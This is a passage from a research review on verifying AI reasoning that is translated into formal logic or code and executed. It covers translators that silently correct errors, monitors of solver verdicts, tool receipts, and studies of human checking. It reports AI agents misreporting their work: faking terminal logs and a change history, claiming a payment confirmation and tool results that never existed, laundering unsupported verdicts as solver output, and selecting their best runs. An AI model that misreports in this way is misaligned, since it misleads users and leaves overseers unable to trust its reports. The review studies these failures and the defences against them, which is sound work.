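lower bound = ½ × (share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted) + ½ × (share of altered steps whose translation it proved) + (share of all translations that were unusable)

The formula halves the first two rates because correct steps make up half of all the translations and altered steps the other half. Suppose a system translates 1,000 correct steps and 1,000 altered ones. The prover refutes 40 translations of correct steps and proves 200 of altered steps, and 100 of the 2,000 translations are unusable. The lower bound on the rate of unfaithful translations is 2% + 10% + 5% = 17%. The true rate may be higher because the prover sometimes fails to settle a statement and because the formula ignores semantic drift. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system translates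 unfaithfully, but a low score is only weak evidence that it translates faithfully.

Four of the systems were small models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean. Goedel had the best overall score of the four, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald well behind. Goedel introduced the fewest errors and was the only one of them to produce usable output more than 90% of the time on the three harder problem sets. But it also silently corrected the most mistakes in its input. When Cornish and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's alterations with cruder ones made by fixed rules, such as changing a number, the share of Goedel's translations the prover could prove rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets. They suspect a strong translator can detect and correct cruder mistakes more easily.

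The other four were general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus. All of them silently corrected less than the specialised systems, and Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower bound below Goedel's on every problem set. Cornish and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since developers train specialised translators to produce statements that Lean can prove, and a corrected statement is easier to prove than one that keeps the mistake. The instructions may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers told the general-purpose models not to correct mathematical errors and showed them two false statements with faithful translations.

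Some silent corrections repair the error. Given the step 2 × 54 = 118, StepFun wrote a theorem with 108 instead. Others make the statement true by accident. In one problem, *x* is a real number with 3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) is 45, but the altered step gave 51. Kimina declared *x* a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so Lean could prove anything from this impossible premise, including 51. Even Opus 4.7, given the false formula "change = amount paid + total cost", wrote it as both the assumption and the conclusion.

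A system that checks a model's reasoning will miss an error if the translator silently corrects it. Suppose the model's written working treats 40 lb as 40 kg and arrives at 25 ml of syrup. If the translator writes 18.1 kg instead, the check passes and the overseer concludes that the step is fine, but the patient still gets 25 ml. Silent correction does less harm in a system that runs the translation to get its answer, because the user would receive the corrected dose of 11.34 ml.

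### What the checks catch and miss

Comparing the locked translation with the finished file takes almost no effort and catches any axioms the model added during the proof. The software could also prevent such additions by accepting only the proof from the model and pasting it below the locked axioms. Neither measure would help in Dana's case, because `h2` was wrong from the start.

Trying to prove both a claim and its negation exposes contradictory axioms, since both attempts will succeed. It can also expose a faulty question, as it did in FOLIO. But this test would catch only the last of the four errors in the ward puzzle. With the other three, Lean can prove that Dana is vaccinated and can't prove that she isn't, just as with a sound translation.

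Perturbation tests like FaithformBench measure how a translator usually behaves, so they are more useful for choosing a translator than for judging a particular translation. An overseer could adapt the idea to a single answer, for example by changing "40 lb" to "40 kg" in the syrup question and asking for a new program. If the dose is still 25 ml, the translation probably ignored the unit. This works only if the overseer thinks to change the detail that the model got wrong.

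Another way to check a translation is to reverse it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* tested this on Texas statutes. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, at least one of the translations is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a condition dropped in the first translation will usually be missing from the later ones too.

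*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) translates each question many times. A model drafts 20 plans in English for turning the text into constraints, then writes a program from each plan. A solver tests every answer option against each program. On a multiple-choice test, exactly one option should fit. The system discards programs that no option fits, because their constraints contradict each other, and programs that several options fit, because they are ambiguous. It then chooses the most common answer among the remaining programs.

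Discarding bad programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4% on the law school admission questions where most of Logic-LM's formulas had failed. Without this filtering, using 20 programs instead of 10 raised accuracy by less than one point. Filtering made almost no difference on three easier sets of problems, where accuracy was already close to 100%.

Ni and colleagues also looked at 51 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong. In 19 of them, the system had discarded every program, so an overseer would have known there was no answer. In the other 32, about 15% of the questions the system answered, wrong programs passed the check and decided the vote. Newer models do much better on this test (93.9% for GPT-5.2), but some no longer need the method. Kimi K2.5 scored 95.7% by reasoning in prose and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune.

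The method also uses about three times as many tokens as sampling the same number of written solutions. It depends on the question having exactly one right option. The faulty syrup program would pass, because it returns exactly one number. If all 20 programs overlooked the pounds, they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

Another result from Ni and colleagues shows that error messages can become rarer while accuracy falls. With a single program per question, they varied how many times GPT-4o could repair code that wouldn't run. Going from two repairs to three increased the share of programs that ran from 97.4% to 97.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5%, so an overseer who tracked only crashes would have seen an improvement.

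### Matching the text to the formula part by part

All of these checks look for indirect signs of a bad translation. The direct approach is to compare the text with the formula phrase by phrase. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can do this. An evaluator links each phrase to the piece of Lean that expresses it and labels the link faithful or unfaithful. It also marks any phrase or piece of Lean that has no counterpart. In the ward puzzle, it should link "visited the ward" to `h2` and label the link unfaithful.

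Their main example comes from a linear algebra textbook. A theorem mentions a vector space *V*, and a published Lean version assumes that its scalars are complex numbers. Earlier in the book, the author says that the scalars can be real or complex, so the Lean version covers only one of the theorem's two cases. The theorem and the Lean code look compatible to a reader who hasn't seen that earlier passage.

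Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 460 such pairs with 4,982 links. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight tested models at finding defects, judged whether translations were faithful overall with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. In most failures, it hadn't linked the relevant phrase to anything, so it never judged that phrase.

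A monitor like this can already help an overseer decide whether to reject a translation. It is much less useful for identifying what needs repair, so anyone who fixes the reported defect should have the whole translation checked again.

The result also depends on the overseer supplying the background. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from 85 pairs for which the right verdict depended on it. Astra identified only 28.2% of cases as undecidable and gave a definite verdict in the rest. When they supplied text that settled the meaning one way or the other, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. Many everyday questions come without such background. For example, a tenant who asks about "ordinary wear" is unlikely to attach the relevant case law.

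People can do the matching too, but slowly. Four specialists spent about eight person-months annotating the benchmark, or roughly two to three hours per item. Spending that long is reasonable for a theorem that other mathematicians will build on, but not for checking one dose of syrup.

### When the translation is easier to read

Reading a translation instead of the reasoning it replaces saves the most effort when a problem takes far longer to solve than to state, as with a long deduction from a few short rules. In Case 177, by contrast, the reasoning fits in a sentence (the games were in Tokyo, so the winner in Tokyo won the games), but to follow the formal version, the reader has to work out what several invented predicates mean and whether they match.

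A short formula can still be hard to check, because a wrong translation may differ from the right one by a single symbol. An overseer who doesn't know that ∃ means "some" and ∀ means "every" can't check a formula that uses them.

To measure the difference, researchers could have one model solve the same problems both in prose and by translating them into code or logic. Some reviewers would see the question with the written reasoning, and others would see the question with the translation and the solver's result. Both groups would have equal time. The errors should be the model's own, because planting the same number in each format would hide any difference in how often the model makes them. The main outcomes would be the share of all answers that are wrong but that reviewers accept, and how often reviewers raise false alarms.

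Experts would also have to grade the meaning of the translations and not only their answers, because otherwise DeepSeek-R1's medal axiom would count as a success. The researchers could then lengthen the deductions while keeping the number of rules the same, to find the length at which overseers who read the translation start to miss fewer errors.

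## Does the final answer report what was actually run?

The answer can be wrong even when the translation and the run are correct, because in most systems the model writes the text that the user reads. The model could report 13.1 ml when the syrup program returned 11.34, or run nothing and write that the program returned 13.1 ml. The answer looks the same either way, but there is a real result to compare it with only in the first case.

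### From verdict to conclusion

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, by Zunchen Huang and Songgaojun Deng, analyses systems that use a solver to answer yes-or-no questions. Every answer passes through the same stages:

*q* → *f* → *v* → *a*

The arrows stand for translation, which turns the question *q* into a formula *f*; execution, which turns *f* into a verdict *v*; and reporting, which turns *v* into an answer *a*. The verdict is "satisfiable" if some values make the formula true and "unsatisfiable" if none do. A separate checker confirms the verdict before the model reports it.

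The user needs a conclusion, which can sound like the opposite of the verdict. To test whether a rule always holds, engineers have the solver search for a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means the rule fails. Let *C*(*v*) be the conclusion that follows from the verdict *v*. The answer restates the verdict as *v′* and gives a conclusion *c′*, and the model can get either wrong. Huang and Deng assume the formula is right, so their results don't cover translation errors.

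Suppose the child may have at most 15 mg per kilogram at once, and a parent asks whether 20 ml of syrup is all right. The program calculates that 20 ml contains 480 mg and this child's limit is about 272 mg, so it returns `over_limit = True`. The correct conclusion is that the parent shouldn't give 20 ml.

Huang and Deng compare three monitors that could check the model's answer:

- **Verdict monitor:** does the restated verdict match the real one (*v′* = *v*)?
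- **Consistency monitor:** does the conclusion follow from the restated verdict (*c′* = *C*(*v′*))?
- **Conclusion monitor:** does the conclusion follow from the real verdict (*c′* = *C*(*v*))?

| The model's answer | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 ml is over the limit, so don't give it" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "20 ml is over the limit, but you can give it" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
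| "20 ml is within the limit, so you can give it" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "20 ml is within the limit, but don't give it" | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The verdict monitor doesn't check the conclusion. It compares "over the limit" with "over the limit" for both of the top two answers, so it can't reject the dangerous one without also rejecting the correct one. "Within the limit, so you can give it" would be a good answer if the program had returned `False`, and the consistency monitor receives nothing that rules that out, because it doesn't use what the program returned. Only the conclusion monitor compares the real result with the final conclusion, so it catches every wrong conclusion and never rejects a right one.

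Using the two weaker monitors together would also catch every wrong conclusion, because any answer that passes both has *v′* = *v* and *c′* = *C*(*v′*), so *c′* = *C*(*v*). The pair would reject the answer in the bottom row, which the conclusion monitor accepts. That is a false alarm by Huang and Deng's definition, since the advice is right. But the parent would still have a false belief about the limit, so a pharmacy might want the stricter check.

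In tests, five open-weight models nearly always reported a verified verdict correctly when nothing interfered. Misleading text placed near the verdict often made them tell the user the opposite. In many of these cases the model still restated the verdict correctly, so the verdict monitor would have accepted the answer. Warning the models about such text helped but didn't solve the problem.

### Displaying the computed conclusion

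To catch every wrong conclusion, a monitor has to compute the right one, *C*(*v*). Software that can compute *C*(*v*) can also display it directly, so that the model can't misreport it. Huang and Deng prove that software can catch every wrong conclusion if and only if it can display the right one, and they recommend displaying it.

Displaying the conclusion also means that a monitor doesn't have to interpret the wording of the answer. In the experiments, the models had to end each answer with two fixed lines for the verdict and the conclusion, but an ordinary answer might say that 20 ml is "a little more than usual", and a monitor would have to decide whether that means yes or no. If the model still writes an explanation, though, a screen could show "No" above a paragraph about why 20 ml is fine, so the designer has to check that paragraph too or leave it out.

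*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies a similar idea to numbers. The model tags each number with the record it came from, and the display software marks the number as verified if it matches that record. The model can't produce the mark by writing "verified" itself, and untagged numbers never get one. Solatorio cites research in which a model received an altered drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. PCN would catch a misreported dose even if nobody had tampered with anything.

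Someone still has to decide how closely a reported number must match the verified value. Solatorio suggests that providers may require exact equality for clinical doses, which would reject 11.3 ml as a report of 11.34. A rule that allows rounding to whole numbers would accept 6% economic growth as a report of 5.7%. The mark also covers only the number. In "Give 11.34 ml every hour", the dose could be marked as verified even if giving it every hour were dangerous. Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

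### Verdicts without a run

All of this assumes that the solver or program ran. *Know Your Limits*, the study of real contracts, shows what can happen when a model supplies the verdict instead. It used 610 pairs of a contract clause and a statement, each labelled by whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Five models translated the pairs into logic. The researchers ran the resulting programs through the Z3 solver, and separately prompted each model to classify the pairs by running the solver.

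| Model | Accuracy, verdict stated by the model | Accuracy, verdict from Z3 | Programs still unusable after three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models often gave a definite verdict, as if it came from the solver, when running the code returned "neutral". The paper calls this scope laundering, and it happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded. The reverse, where the solver reached a correct definite verdict and the model missed it, happened in only 0.7% to 4.4% of cases.

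The models' own verdicts were more accurate than the solver's, so many of the laundered verdicts were probably right. The solver was less accurate partly because some programs never worked. It also answers "neutral" whenever the translation leaves out an assumption that the conclusion needs. For example, one clause limits the use of confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The conclusion that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement follows only if we assume that the agreement states that purpose. A model can make such an assumption without mentioning it.

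A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the version that didn't run the solver. But for a lawyer, a verdict that follows from the clause is different evidence from a model's opinion that it does. The opinion may still be useful if it is labelled as one. The reported rates leave out cases where the model ran nothing but happened to agree with the solver, so they understate how often the model gave a verdict without running anything.

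### Running code and imagining it

Some systems have the model simulate execution on purpose, as Chain of Code does for lines that Python can't run. Gasparro and Ciancarini, in *Operability as Structural Grounding*, measured how much this differs from actually running the code. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on mazes in which it had to collect keys before passing through locked doors. The model either reasoned in prose, wrote a search program and simulated its output, or wrote a program that Python then ran.

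They repeated the comparison with job schedules in Answer Set Programming, where the programmer states constraints and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them.

| Task and model | Prose | Code, imagined output | Code, real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 56% | 100% |
| Mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| Schedules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 13% | 97% |

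The 97% overstates the benefit of a single run, because the model had up to three attempts in that condition, with feedback from the solver. It succeeded on the first attempt 47% of the time, still well above 13%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the differences between prose and imagined output were small enough to be due to chance, so these results don't show that writing code without running it makes answers worse.

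In the mazes, the model often wrote a correct program and then gave a path that the program would not have produced. A reviewer could check every line of the program, rightly approve it, and still accept a wrong answer.

With newer models, accuracy may not reveal the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved all ten of its harder mazes in each condition. But when it imagined the output, its paths were on average 4% longer than the shortest possible, which the program would have found. In one maze, the model reported a path of 52 steps, including a detour to fetch a key from a square it had already crossed. Its program would have picked up the key the first time and finished in 42 steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to imagine the output, it reached its 32,000-token limit on all ten mazes without giving an answer.

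Gasparro and Ciancarini had asked the models to imagine the output, so nobody was misled. In ordinary use, though, an overseer who received the 52-step path along with the program would have good reason to think the program had produced the path. Testing the path wouldn't expose the mistake, because it does lead to the exit. The overseer would need to run the program or have a record that nobody had run it.

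### A record the model can't write

The record of what was run has to come from the software around the model, because a log in the model's own text may be fake and needs checking like any other claim. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects incidents in which coding agents produced fake terminal logs, and one in which an agent made up a project's history of changes after causing a crash.

False reports can also lead to real actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a "Pay" button and reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

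In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) describes a system in which the software around the model issues a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt holds the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, and key facts such as the number of results. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one. If an email search found three messages and the model reports five, the software can compare the numbers and flag the answer.

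Basu tested this on 1,800 answers, two-thirds of which contained planted errors. The system caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented web sources. Real errors may be subtler than these planted ones.

A record can also show that the surrounding software is partly to blame. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs reported tool results even though no tool had run. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model had written its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61%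 of runs with this software and in 93.5% through its built-in tool-calling interface.

Developers can fix that fault by making the model stop and wait after each request, but they need the records to notice it. When Gurram scored Gemini 2.0 Flash by matching words in its answers to a description of the task, the model appeared to succeed 63.4% of the time. When the same answers were checked against the tool calls and their results, they were right 5.6% of the time.

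Even so, the faulty syrup program would get a valid receipt for 25 ml. Basu adds that receipts don't catch false data from a tool, invalid reasoning from true data, or every misleading paraphrase. They also depend on the software that issues them, since anyone who obtains the key can forge one.

A genuine record may also belong to a different claim from the one beside it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested whether software could detect claims moved from one answer to another. Checking the citation and the log separately caught 18% of these swaps. Checking a receipt that tied the claim's exact wording to its source and to the preceding steps caught 99%. But a matching receipt doesn't establish that the source supports the claim. When Hu and colleagues tested support by counting the words that the claim and source shared, all 16 claims designed to fool that test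 passed.

### Answers that depend on many results

When one result settles a question, engineers can close most of the gap between what was run and what the final answer reports. Examples include the syrup dose, the 20 ml question, and many questions about tax, payroll and eligibility for benefits. The remaining risk is mainly in the explanation around the answer.

This remedy needs a rule *C* that turns results into a conclusion, and many questions don't have one. Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether to adopt a new method, and the agent runs 40 experiments and writes a report. No single result determines the recommendation, so the software has nothing to display in place of the agent's recommendation. Huang and Deng show that perfect protection is then impossible, although partial checks can still catch some errors.

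In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, run or measure than the one the paper named. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

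Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that uses the words around a number to find the result it should refer to. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it evaluated, and most of the rest were traceable too, so rejecting every uncertified number would cause more false alarms than correct rejections. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

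A report can mislead even if every number in it can be traced to a real run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. A complete execution record would include the weaker runs, but a reader would have to find them and judge whether leaving them out was fair.

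The company could settle part of this in advance by requiring the average of all runs on a fixed test, which software can compute and display. The agent could then no longer report only its best run. But someone would still have to decide whether that test resembles the company's work and whether the improvement justifies the cost of switching.

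## Do people catch more errors when reasoning is written as a program?

Wrong translations and misreported results do little harm if someone notices them before acting on the answer. A program might make these errors easier to notice, but only if people read it closely. People often accept advice from AI systems without checking it.

### When people bother to check

One explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked 731 people to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a path to it drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

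The drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, which take far longer to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave other participants the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. These participants accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the path drawn, and about as many as those who saw no path. In a small follow-up, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

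The list of directions and the drawing describe the same path, so presentation alone can affect whether people catch a mistake. That is a good reason to think rewriting prose as a program could help. But for someone who can't read code, a program may be hard to check, like the list.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified the explanations in 29 experimental tasks from earlier research. In the five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations did not clearly produce this benefit. The results fit the argument in all 29 tasks, but they are weaker evidence than they look because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

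They also argue that for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful. Someone may guess an answer and justify it afterwards. If the justification lets other people check the answer, they don't need to care how it was reached.

This is awkward for partly executed reasoning, because execution guarantees a form of faithfulness. On Fok and Weld's account, the faulty syrup program helps a pharmacist only if it makes the missing conversion from pounds easier to spot.

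Explanations that people can't easily verify may do harm. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. The AI that advised them was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's choice and its confidence.

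For the law school questions, one of the researchers had written a short argument for each answer that needed one, so even wrong suggestions came with a plausible case. The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5 points better with an explanation, possibly because most could spot the AI's mistakes there anyway.

### School maths in four formats

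*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a program-like format on 125 undergraduates. Each student reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor from the number of six-inch tiles along each side. One solution was correct, and the other nine each had one planted error. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

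Each student saw one of four formats. The first was ordinary text. The second was interactive text, with matching colours for each quantity, a summary of the facts in the question and buttons for moving through the steps. The third had similar aids but presented the reasoning as lines of pseudo-code, which looks like a program but isn't written for a computer to run. The fourth was a diagram in which arrows linked the quantities.

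| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy by more than chance would easily explain. The three formats did not differ reliably from one another, and none was reliably faster to use than plain text.

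People judged solutions correctly 9.0 percentage points more often with the program-like format than with plain text, and 7.1 points more often with interactive text, which has no code. The 1.9-point difference between the two formats is about one more correct judgement in every 53 solutions, and it could be chance. For identifying the faulty step, the difference was 0.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from features such as the colours, summary and buttons, which a designer can add to prose.

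The program format may have been at a disadvantage because, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, its syntax took extra effort for students who weren't used to code. The students also liked its step-by-step display less, with 57% rating it neutrally or positively, compared with 82% for interactive text and 97% for the graph.

Another weakness of the scores is that nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than the average in any format. A format could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. Asking students to identify the faulty step partly guards against this, but the experiment provided little evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have required 18 solutions, which they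 feared would tire participants.

The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and times. At least two of the three are probably copying errors, so the comparisons between individual formats are better evidence.

### Errors that an interpreter would leave

Zhou and colleagues planted nine types of error. The table lists them, adapted to the syrup program, and shows which ones would remain if an interpreter ran the code.

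| Type of error | Example with the syrup | If an interpreter runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 15 × 18.1 = 262 | Removed |
| Contradictory step | Finds a dose of 272 mg, then uses 227 mg | Mostly removed, because later lines reuse the stored value |
| Counting | Counts four listed doses as five | Removed if the program does the counting |
| Wrong value from the question | Uses 14 mg per kilogram instead of 15 | Survives |
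| Unit conversion | Multiplies pounds by 2.2 instead of dividing | Survives |
| Wrong operation | Divides by 15 instead of multiplying | Survives |
| Missing step | Never converts pounds to kilograms | Survives |
| Invented fact | Adds a second medicine | Survives |
| Wrong formula | Bases the dose on height | Survives |

Execution would remove at most about three of the nine. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had to look for all nine, because no interpreter had corrected the arithmetic in the pseudo-code. Their 82.5% therefore does not estimate how well people would check executed reasoning, where nearly all the remaining errors would be among the types in the lower part of the table.

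Students were not clearly better at catching those errors in the program-like format. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any of the nine error types, although the interactive formats tended to score higher on most. But the experiment was too small to rule out that a program makes wrong values considerably easier to spot. Each student saw each type once, so there were only about 31 judgements per type in each format, and the difference between two formats has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

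The effect probably varies by type of error. A program puts its inputs where a reader can check them against the question, which should help with wrong values. It may help less with a missing step, because the remaining lines look complete without it. A wrong operation may even be harder to see in code, where `/` and `*` are single characters, than in a sentence about dividing the dose per kilogram by the child's weight instead of multiplying.

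### Plans, subquestions and simple steps

People may also misjudge which format helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed GPT-5's solutions in six formats to 50 participants recruited through university classes. The problems involved school maths, logic or facts from several documents. None of the formats was a program, but two divide the work in a way that partly resembles translation followed by execution. In one, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In the other, it breaks the question into subquestions and answers them in order.

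| Format | Planted errors noticed | False alarms on correct solutions | Faulty step located | Would rely on it (1–5) | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3.32 | 3 |
| Simple steps | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 4.04 | 11 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 3.37 | 0 |
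| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 3.88 | 13 |
| Subquestions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 3.52 | 11 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 3.54 | 7 |

The second column counts "I cannot determine" as noticing an error, and the fourth includes only cases where the person picked a specific step. The last column leaves out five people who saw no difference or weren't sure.

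Of 50 participants, 24 found plans or subquestions most helpful, compared with 11 for simple steps. Sixteen said subquestions best helped them evaluate a solution critically, while six said simple steps did. But with simple steps, participants raised the fewest false alarms and were best at locating the faulty step.

Lim and colleagues conclude that simple step-by-step text supports checking better than the formats people prefer. The evidence is uneven. People noticed between 92% and 96% of planted errors in every format, and simple steps were at the bottom of that range. Simple steps and subquestions differed by only three false alarms, which could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors (95% with simple steps, 57% with plans) is harder to dismiss, but all the planted errors came from nine problems, so a few awkwardly placed ones could have had a large effect.

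The participants' trust ratings are also hard to interpret because the solutions they rated had no planted errors. Trust in those solutions was deserved, and the ratings can't show whether people would also have trusted wrong ones. People said they would rely most on simple steps, followed by plans. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify the reasoning) to 5 (wouldn't), plans scored 2.64 and simple steps 2.44. Lim and colleagues see a risk in high trust combined with little intention to verify.

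The direct answer scored 1.84 on the same scale, so people were most inclined to verify when they saw the least reasoning. If a program has the same effect as other visible reasoning, it could make people less inclined to check while making checking easier.

*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) studied the error messages that programmers see when Python code crashes. Participants rated messages rewritten by a language model as more readable than Python's own, but the objective results again did not match the ratings. A developer who chooses between displays by asking reviewers which one they like could easily pick one that helps them less.

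### What happens when the steps have really run

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues showed people steps that a computer had run, or told them that a computer had run the steps. Students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could press buttons to step through the pseudo-code as though running it, but a language model had generated every screen in advance. The two experiments therefore don't show what happens when execution removes some errors, or whether it falsely reassures people.

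*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with a chatbot that answers questions about food and disease. A language model turns each question into database queries, an ordinary database runs them, and a model writes the answer from the results. Five students used it with a display that listed the search terms the system had recognised and the facts it had retrieved.

Lee and colleagues planted faults in the parts around the database. For example, they swapped the meanings of positive and negative links to a disease in the model's instructions, so a query could run successfully but search for the opposite of what the user wanted. The students tended to stick with the chatbot's answer and trust the structured evidence too much.

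Some errors were visible only as omissions. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the display listed gout but not spinach, because the system had not recognised spinach as a food to look up. Even if every query behind the display had run correctly, the user would still have had to notice the missing row to catch the error.

Lee and colleagues then built an interface that shows the evidence before the answer and lets users correct the search. Six people with experience in food science used it to trace some discrepancies to their source. But they had no way to notice a fact missing from both the search results and their own knowledge.

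These observations fit the worry about false reassurance, but they come from very few people. Nobody used a version in which the queries hadn't run, so we can't tell whether execution, the neat tables or the fluent answer caused the excess trust.

### An experiment that varies execution and the label

Because invented output can look just like real output, running the code can change a reviewer's decision only if it removes errors or the reviewer learns that the code was run. Researchers could separate these effects with five groups of reviewers.

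| Group | What reviewers see | Source of the values | Label on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Step-by-step prose | Model | None |
| Unrun program | Code with its results | Model | None |
| Run program | Code with its results | Interpreter | None |
| Badge | Code with its results | Interpreter | "Executed", above the whole solution |
| Line labels | Code with its results | Interpreter | "Executed" or "not checked against the question", beside each part |

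Every group would see the same colours, summary and buttons, so these could not explain differences between groups. Comparing text with the unrun program would measure the effect of the program form alone. Comparing the unrun program with the run program would measure what execution adds when readers aren't told about it, and the badge would test the effect of telling them. The line labels would test whether describing the guarantee accurately prevents any harm the badge causes.

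Each reviewer would judge 16 solutions. Eight would be correct, four would have an error in the translation, two would have an arithmetic error, and two would report a number different from the one their steps produced. In the three groups with an interpreter, execution would remove the arithmetic errors, leaving ten correct solutions and six wrong ones. The researchers should keep those two problems in the analysis, because removing errors before anyone has to look for them is an advantage of execution.

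The main result would be how many of the 16 solutions people wrongly accepted, together with the number of false alarms. The share of translation errors they caught would matter almost as much, because every group that saw code would see the same translation errors.

Both sides of the argument depend on the badge. Reviewers can save attention by skipping the arithmetic only if they know it ran, which the badge shows. But the badge may also lead them to skip the unit conversion. If reviewers of the run program catch more translation errors with the badge than without it, they are using the saved attention well. If they catch fewer, the badge is falsely reassuring them, and the measured rates would show whether the loss is large enough to reach the break-even point calculated earlier.

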